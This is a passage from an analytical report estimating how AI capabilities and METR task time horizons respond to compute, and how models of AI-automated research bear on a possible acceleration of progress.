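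The acceleration may not be real, because the method also found one in 38% of simulated records that had none. The measured increase of 1.95 times also fell just short of the threshold of 2 times. METR's time horizons sped up at around the same time, which makes a chance result less likely, although the two measures cover many of the same models.

If the change is real, steady growth in training compute can't explain it. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models. Using the average effect of compute in the Llama families, that growth adds about 0.24 units a year. This leaves 0.11 units a year for everything else before April 2024 and 0.45 afterwards, a fourfold rise.

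GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, are another example. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. By the Llama estimates, a gain of 0.56 units would take about 28 times as much compute if the methods stayed the same, or 16 to 106 times depending on the model family. Yet GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and scored 2.51.

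Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 can't isolate the effect of training compute, because the models differ in both method and kind of compute. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which uses more compute at run time, while GPT-4.5 is not. The comparison therefore doesn't show that compute had stopped helping. Training compute would appear to help little if GPT-4.5 barely beat a smaller model trained in the same way.

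Some evidence suggests that reasoning explains much of the gap. A commenter on the MIRI analysis notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 on the index of ten benchmarks when it reasons at length and 41 when it doesn't. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. A tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.39 units on the Rosetta Stone scale, which would cover about two-thirds of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That calculation assumes the gain on those tests carries over to the wider set of benchmarks.

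Reasoning can't be the whole explanation if the trend changed in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, though the exact month is uncertain. Better data may also have played a part. Epoch AI says that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. It considers better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods, whose benefits grow only as training runs get larger.

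The index is therefore better evidence of a shift towards reinforcement learning, run-time compute and better data than of a weak response to pre-training. The shift has also made training compute a poorer guide to the scores of recent models.

### A ceiling on the direct response

The estimates of algorithmic progress disagree by a factor of 20 or more, but they imply a much narrower range for the effect of compute. The best capability score has risen by about 0.55 units a year. If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, then

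direct gain per tenfold increase = 0.55 ÷ (log₁₀ of compute growth + log₁₀ of algorithmic gain)

With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the first term in the brackets is 0.61. The table shows what each rate of algorithmic progress would imply.

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Direct gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 units |
| 3 times | 0.50 units |
| 6 times | 0.40 units |
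| 16 times | 0.30 units |
| 60 times | 0.23 units |

The ceiling of 0.9 units holds under all the estimates. It assumes only that newer methods and data did not make models worse, in which case compute can't have contributed more than the whole improvement. It also holds for methods whose benefit grows with scale, provided they were at least as good as the old ones at both the smaller and the larger scale. The three Llama families give 0.28 to 0.46 units per tenfold increase in compute, well below the ceiling.

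The ceiling depends on how fast training compute grew, and would rise to about 1.15 units if the compute used to train the best models grew only threefold a year. The years before April 2024 are safer to use because reasoning models had not yet appeared. The score rose more slowly over that period, and the ceiling falls to just under 0.6 units if the change in trend was real.

The lower figures are less secure. The value of 0.23 comes from applying MIRI's rate of catch-up to the frontier, where progress may be slower, and from assuming that algorithms multiply compute by the same factor at every scale. The Llama comparison, which covers twelve models from one developer, is still the best direct evidence that the response isn't close to zero.

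## Task time horizons under a compute slowdown

Forecasters can't use a ceiling in capability units to predict when AI systems will be able to do a month of human work. METR gives its time horizons in minutes and hours, so forecasters have tried to work out how horizons respond to compute, and particularly what would happen to them if developers could no longer increase compute as quickly as they have since 2019.

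### How METR measures a horizon

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent tries every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

The agent's chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

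The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. That makes the time horizons too long. But if they are all too long by the same factor, their growth rate is unaffected, and so is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute, which depends only on growth rates.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

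### A model in which compute drives progress

The model by Whitfill and colleagues described earlier rests on two equations. The first relates the time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

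where E is the compute spent on experiments. The first equation implies that

growth of Y = direct elasticity × (growth of C + growth of A)

with each growth rate measured as the yearly change in the logarithm. To find the growth of A, divide the second equation by A. The growth rate is then proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which requires

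growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress approaches this rate with a half-life of months while compute is growing quickly. They assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then the growth rate of research compute times the total elasticity given earlier, direct elasticity × (1 + λ/β).

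Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the direct elasticity must also have been constant, which makes F a power law. If the elasticity stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

This conclusion depends heavily on the second equation. If algorithms had improved by the same percentage every year regardless of compute, both records would look equally steady. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a direct elasticity of 0.454 and algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year. With those values and compute growing fivefold a year, halving the growth rate of compute would cut horizon growth by 28% if algorithms improved independently of compute, and by 50% in their model.

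The elasticity estimate of 0.454 comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ mainly in compute. It means that ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizons against training compute on logarithmic scales and fitted a line to each combination of family and benchmark, using the same slope for all of them. The shared slope explained 91% of the variation within these groups, or 95% after they allowed for Llama models having been trained on the same amount of text regardless of size.

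The check covers only two model families and about four orders of magnitude of compute. Most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones. The results also level off somewhat at the top of that range, which would mean added compute helps less at larger scales.

### What OpenAI's compute plan implies

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used

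future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

They estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and data from Epoch AI, leaving out the compute used to serve customers. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to make some guesses about which chips the company used, what the chips cost and how heavily they were used. For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, reported in the press in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

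AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone was already further away, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after compute growth slows. Suppose the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, in 2030, while one due at the start of 2035 would arrive seven years late, in 2042.

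The delays are even longer if returns to compute level off. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a version of their model with a declining elasticity, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. They therefore treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns are falling. That bound holds only within the model, and they describe the OpenAI scenario as primarily illustrative.

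In the model, only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to accelerate progress without more compute. Another version of the model includes human researchers. If they account for about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic research and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The forecast therefore depends little on human hiring, but it might change a lot if AI systems could do the same research.

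### Working out the total elasticity

The two growth rates give a simple estimate of the total response. A doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/207), or 3.4, each year. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. Taking the higher figure,

total elasticity = ln 3.4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.76

Ten times the compute would then go with a horizon about 5.8 times as long.

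The elasticity of 0.76 measures the total effect of compute only if compute caused all the growth in horizons, directly or through better algorithms. If extra researchers or better data contributed independently, the true elasticity is lower. Given these growth rates, 0.76 is therefore an upper limit for the period, as long as no other change shortened horizons.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days when METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models, but the trend for recent models became steeper.

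| Period | Doubling time | Yearly growth in horizon | Elasticity if compute grows 5 times a year | If it grows 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The type of compute also matters. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's total research compute and its time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, which gives an elasticity of about 1 for the earlier period.

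### Why the estimate more than doubled

The elasticity rises from 0.76 to 1.8 because horizons grew faster while the calculation still assumes that compute grew fivefold a year. At 1.8, ten times the compute would make the horizon about 60 times as long. There are several reasons to doubt that compute itself became so much more effective.

About a third of the rise comes from the switch to new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which gives an elasticity of 1.4. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when the tasks changed, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

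The time-horizon scale may exaggerate progress over the period that gives the 89-day figure, because Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI systems. METR's estimates rise from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so models moved through most of that range during this period.

Errors in task lengths probably matter less. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for them might reduce the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out reductions anywhere from 0 to 60%. If the latest horizon were 30% shorter and the horizon from two years earlier stayed the same, the elasticity would fall only from 1.8 to about 1.7.

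Reinforcement learning is the most plausible cause of any real acceleration. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend. It argues that developers got this gain almost for free, because their total compute costs grew no faster than before.

OpenAI's data on pre-training support the same conclusion. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's measure of prediction error changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If so, most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training stages and reasoning. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph partly reflects how the company measured the error, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

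With an elasticity of 0.76, the relevant compute would have had to grow about 42-fold a year to produce the 89-day doubling. Compute for reinforcement learning may have grown that fast for a while, but not once it took up a large part of the training budget.

AI speeding up AI research is a less likely explanation for this period. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes an acceleration at Anthropic that METR dates to around October 2025, close to the end of the data behind the 89-day figure.

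These explanations lead to very different forecasts for a compute slowdown. The table compares three explanations of the same 17-fold yearly growth. If the growth rate of compute halves, compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold.

| Account of the faster growth | Future yearly growth if compute grows 5 times a year | If the growth rate of compute halves |
|---|---|---|
| Compute became more effective, with an elasticity of 1.8 | 17 times | 4.1 times |
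| Another cause added to an elasticity of 0.76, and will continue | 17 times | 9.3 times |
| Another cause added to an elasticity of 0.76, but has run out | 3.4 times | 1.8 times |

The model by Whitfill and colleagues fits the first account, in which horizon growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, falls by half. In the second account, it falls by about a fifth. The third gives the slowest growth, even though the compute slowdown reduces growth by the same absolute amount as in the second.

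A contributor to *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* takes a view close to the third account, treating reinforcement learning as having moved progress forward by one year. The contributor expects compute growth to slow because a 5-gigawatt data centre would cost about $200 billion. On this view, AI systems would pass a one-month horizon at 50% reliability by 2030–2032, but not at 80%.

### Comparing models directly

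Another way to estimate the elasticity is to plot each model's horizon against its training compute. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* did this with METR's horizons and Epoch AI's compute estimates. The slope on logarithmic scales was 0.694, so models trained with ten times the compute tended to have horizons about five times as long.

The slope of 0.694 mixes the effects of compute and algorithms, because later models usually had both more compute and better algorithms. Qwen2 72B used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. If the direct elasticity is 0.454, the slope implies that algorithms improved about 3.4-fold for every tenfold rise in compute across the sample. It doesn't show whether the added compute made that improvement possible.

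Compute explained 73% of the variation in horizons, but release date was more closely correlated with them. The data left out several important models, including o1, o3 and Claude 4 Opus, because Epoch AI had no estimate of their training compute. One commenter pointed out that R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained with substantial reinforcement learning, lay above the line through the earlier GPT models. Another thought the correlation with compute would be stronger if the sample included well-designed models of all sizes, rather than mainly the best models of their time.

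Fitting only the GPT models gave a closer fit and a slope of 0.509, but this fit used just four points. After five more tenfold increases in compute, the horizons predicted by the two slopes would differ by a factor of about eight.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Effect of ten times the compute on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen families | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Four GPT models | 0.51 | 3.2 times |
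| Wider set of models | 0.69 | 4.9 times |
| Growth rates, 2019 to 2025 | 0.76 | 5.8 times |
| Growth rates since 2024 | 1.8 | About 60 times |

The first row is closest to a direct response, and each later row includes more progress from other sources. Once we account for this, the first four rows agree fairly well. However, they share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

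### Too few long tasks

The METR record has become less useful for estimating growth as models have approached the limit of its tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set, only 31 take people an estimated eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the earlier set had just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its models' horizons by training on similar work, even unintentionally.

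METR fits a curve to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, and it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate that point well. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every seven months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than two years.

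In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If compute growth had slowed at that point, the chart could not have shown whether horizon growth slowed too.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful.

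Data from real work suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's type of curve to these four figures gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, faster than the 2019–2025 trend but slower than the 89-day one. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely changed, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because none of OpenAI's success rates came close to 80%, and the mix of tasks researchers gave agents may have changed.

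Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers that a computer can check. METR's own 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between the two in OpenAI's data could mean that success on such tasks poorly predicts reliability in messier work. If so, an elasticity estimated from METR's tasks would overstate how much added compute improves reliable performance on real research.

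## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their time-horizon model that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. But OpenAI's agents already complete some of the company's research tasks without help, and a developer with more chips can run more agents. Added compute can therefore increase research labor as well as the number of experiments. If the agents find better algorithms, the same chips can run more agents. Several economic models estimate how much this feedback adds to the total effect of compute on AI progress, and whether it could keep speeding up progress even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

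### The research-feedback equation

Most of these models use the same equation for algorithmic progress as Whitfill and colleagues, with total research effort, R, in place of experimental compute:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the useful work a unit of compute can do. λ is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A makes further ideas harder to find and slows progress by about 24% unless research effort rises.

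Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up as A improves if λ/β, the return to research, is above 1. In the table, λ is 0.6, the first doubling of A takes a year, and only β varies.

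| | λ/β = 0.75 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the first doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time for the fifth | 21 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Time for the tenth | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Time for all ten | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

With a return of 0.75, the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold over the ten doublings, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. With a return of 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that the equation gives infinite efficiency in less than eight years. Real progress would reach some limit first, so GATE slows software progress as it approaches a ceiling. The growth rate has fallen by half when software is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale.

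### What the feedback adds to the response to compute

The equation also shows how much extra compute is worth when AI systems do the research. Research effort then grows as fast as compute and software efficiency combined. Over the long run, software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. If λ/β is below 1, it follows that

total elasticity = direct elasticity ÷ (1 − λ/β)

With a return of 0.75, the total response is four times the direct response. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the total response at the same return is only 1.75 times the direct response, because better algorithms do not produce more researchers in that model.

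The full effect takes a long time to arrive. In the 0.75 column of the table, ten times the compute would after five years make software about 60 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and eventually 1,000 times as efficient.

When the return, λ/β, is near the threshold of 1, small errors in estimating it greatly change the estimate of the total response. Raising the return from 0.75 to 0.9 increases the total response from four to ten times the direct one. Above 1, the total response has no finite elasticity, and more compute just makes the acceleration happen sooner. Bounding the total response therefore requires a good upper limit on λ/β.

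### Returns to research in the past

When efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Moore's law is the best-known example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density that doubles every two years grows by about 35% a year on a logarithmic scale, while effort that rises 18-fold over about four decades grows by about 7%. The return is therefore about 5.

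Ideas can thus become much harder to find while the return stays far above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom and colleagues as evidence that steady progress, in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, has required ever more research effort. The rising effort shows that β is above zero, but an acceleration driven by AI researchers depends on whether β is smaller than λ.

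The return for chips does not apply to software. Better chip designs also help only once factories have built the chips, whereas better software lets developers do more with the chips they already have.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated returns in several areas of software. Their data were by far the best for the chess engine Stockfish, for which GATE reports a λ of about 0.4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares their estimate for chess with estimates by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and by Ho and Whitfill (2025), and adds a new estimate for the compute needed to run language models. The figure for graphics chips comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 model.

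| Field | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips (Davidson) | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 |
| Chess software (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Training language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

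All but one of the software ranges include 1 and so leave open whether progress would accelerate. Even values drawn from a single study fall on both sides of 1. GATE uses a return of 1.25 for software, based on Erdil and colleagues' results across several fields, but their estimate for chess alone is 0.83.

The estimated return depends partly on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and that staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives the return of 1.07. If research effort also includes experimental compute, it grows about 3.2-fold a year and the return falls to 0.8. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise the return to more than 4. The sector may be the better unit if companies learn a lot from each other's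 work.

Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. The four that Tadepalli combines range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, which would put the return between 0.1 and 1.4. The lowest estimate leaves out improvements whose benefit grows with scale. The periods also differ, because the staff data start in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

Even a better count of researchers would not separate their contribution to progress from that of other inputs. If larger training runs or more experiments produced much of the progress, dividing it by the growth in staff overstates the researchers' contribution.

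### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The simple equation also assumes that more AI researchers always mean more research effort, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no spare chips for experiments might make little progress.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how research effort changes when the number of researchers rises and experimental compute stays fixed, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

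| Number of researchers | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 270 times |

When σ is below 1, research effort can never exceed a fixed limit, which is twice the starting level in this example. AI researchers alone then can't sustain an acceleration unless β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would also have produced accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

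When σ is above 1, the original condition applies and λ/β must exceed 1. When σ is 1, the threshold depends on compute's share of research effort. If that share is two-thirds, λ/β must exceed 3, which is higher than all the central estimates for software.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

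Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the compute input. Methods that work in a small model can fail in a large one, so a useful experiment may need more compute as leading models grow. They therefore divided research compute by the compute used to train a leading model, to count how many experiments near that scale a company could run. If both quantities rise tenfold, the company can run no more large experiments than before. With this definition the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

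The two estimates disagree because, relative to wages, a unit of compute became much cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive, since the size of leading models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute as it became cheaper, which is consistent with compute being able to replace staff. The share they spent on large experiments also grew, even though each one became more expensive, as would happen if staff could not replace experiments.

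The data are too limited to show which definition is right. There are only 27 observations, and most of the variation comes from companies increasing their training compute over time. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which particularly weakens the second estimate.

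Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The difference wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly give some research teams more staff and others more compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective but would at least concern current research.

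### Data and judgement in Davidson's model and GATE

In Davidson's 2023 version of the Biological Anchors model, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows, including research tasks. Automating research speeds up further progress. GATE takes several parameters and methods from Davidson's model, including the FLOP gap.

GATE shows how such models combine measurements with guesses.

| Parameter | Default | Basis |
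|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 10¹⁸ FLOP a year | Price and speed of an H100 chip |
| Return to hardware research | 5.2 | Davidson's analysis of graphics chips, 2006 to 2022 |
| Return to software research | 1.25 | Estimates by Erdil and colleagues |
| Extra research labour from 1% more spending | 0.35% | Judgement |
| Initial spending on software research | $5 billion a year | 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, both rough guesses |
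| Maximum gain in software efficiency | 10,000 times | Several rough arguments |

The figure of 0.35% lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14, because GATE measures research effort in dollars and assumes that much of any extra money does not buy extra labour. With β at 0.32, the return to research is 1.25 for labour and 0.44 for spending. Ignoring the ceiling, ten times the research labour would eventually make software about 18 times as efficient, while ten times the spending would make it about 2.7 times as efficient.

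In GATE, better software does not directly produce more research, because the equation contains spending instead of researchers. AI speeds up research by making the economy richer, which leaves more to invest. GATE therefore needs no assumption about how well AI systems can replace scientists, but it omits the direct feedback that would drive a software-only acceleration.

The ceiling is the least certain value in the table. One argument in GATE estimates the least compute that could in principle have trained an image-recognition system, which suggests room for a gain of about ten billion times. Davidson found a gap of about a trillionfold between the compute a human brain uses in its first thirty years and his median estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI. Users can set GATE's ceiling anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times. With a ceiling of 50 times, even a high return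 to research would bring only a brief acceleration.

### The AI 2027 model and its successor

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drew on a model that extrapolated METR's time horizons. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes 5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose it starts at one hour and an AI system needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to replace a human programmer. The horizon reaches that length in 34 months. If it started a thousand times shorter, at under four seconds, it would still take only 45 months. With a constant doubling time of 5 months, the same change would add more than four years.

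In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued that the model's accelerating curve had little support from theory or evidence and fitted METR's earlier data poorly, and that the forecast depended too little on what AI systems could currently do. The forecasters accepted some of his criticisms and revised the model. But they defended the idea of an accelerating curve, because an AI system that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

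Their defence gives a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right rate, and the dates depend on both.

In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which explicitly models the research process, including coding labour, experimental compute and research taste (the ability to choose promising experiments). Its forecast for the full automation of coding was a few years later than the earlier model's. The estimate of how fast horizons grow draws on METR's record, but estimates of the horizon needed to automate coding and of how quickly AI systems acquire research taste still depend heavily on judgement.

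*Agreements Have a Clock* takes some of the group's later judgements as inputs. It assumes that AI would need 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and that research on the same compute becomes ten times as fast over that period. Because of this speedup and growing compute, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. The other parameters have to match the 18-month target, so the result is not independent evidence of a rapid acceleration.

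Its research elasticity of one half is also an assumption. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a two-year pause in AI development would leave developers with 16 times the compute. With an elasticity of one half, research would then resume at four times its previous speed. An elasticity of 1 would make it 16 times as fast, and GATE's 0.14, which strictly applies to spending, only 1.5 times as fast. These three values would give very different estimates of how quickly a country could catch up after secretly breaking such a pause.

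### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities, and how much more research those capabilities make possible. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and avoid modelling every step of research.

A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, if better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. If each extra point increases research effort by 15%, the original gain increases effort by about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return to research of 1, so this produces another 1% gain in efficiency, and the feedback is just strong enough to sustain itself. If each point adds less than 15%, progress slows unless people supply more researchers or compute.

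Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply that each point has added around 9% since the launch of coding agents. The original gain of 1% then leads to a further gain of only about 0.6%, so the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration. By the same reasoning as before, it would still eventually make the total response to compute about 2.4 times the direct response, even without counting extra experiments.

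The threshold depends on the return to research. The estimate of 1.89 for language models would lower it to about 8%, which is below the present 9%. The chess estimate of 0.83 would raise it to more than 18%.

The 9% is also weak evidence because it relies on what engineers report about their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at about four times. Research may also speed up less than coding does, since engineers may have to wait for experiments to finish.

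Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress did not speed up to match, the return to research is lower than 1. But Cunningham and colleagues see signs that each gain in capability now helps research more than it used to, so a calculation based on past data could soon be out of date.

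A short acceleration would not prove that the feedback can sustain itself. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for that process to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making existing calculations run faster, and less with designing new networks.

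For the same reason, AI systems could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. A forecaster who measured only their ability to improve algorithms would overestimate how much the added research had improved AI's wider usefulness.

### Two conditions for a lasting acceleration

Tadepalli objects to treating many weak AI researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work each unit of compute produces. Acceleration lasts only if both improve quickly.

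If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total research effort. Under the model's central assumptions, AI that can do half of all research tasks can raise total research effort at most 5.9-fold, however much compute it has. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same compute over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

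Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons. Under the assumed spread of task lengths, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work that previously needed people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency, as given earlier, is 1.07. Both estimates have wide ranges, and in a simulation that varied all the inputs, 49% of runs produced a lasting acceleration.

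Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

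These percentages depend on the ranges and weights that Tadepalli chose. Tadepalli gives half of the weight for efficiency to an estimate based on the prices of openly available models, and using that estimate alone would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.4. One weakness of the capability estimate is that only 15 of the timed tasks used to estimate the spread of task lengths took people more than four hours. Counting all tasks longer than one hour would cut the capability return by more than half, to about 1.4.

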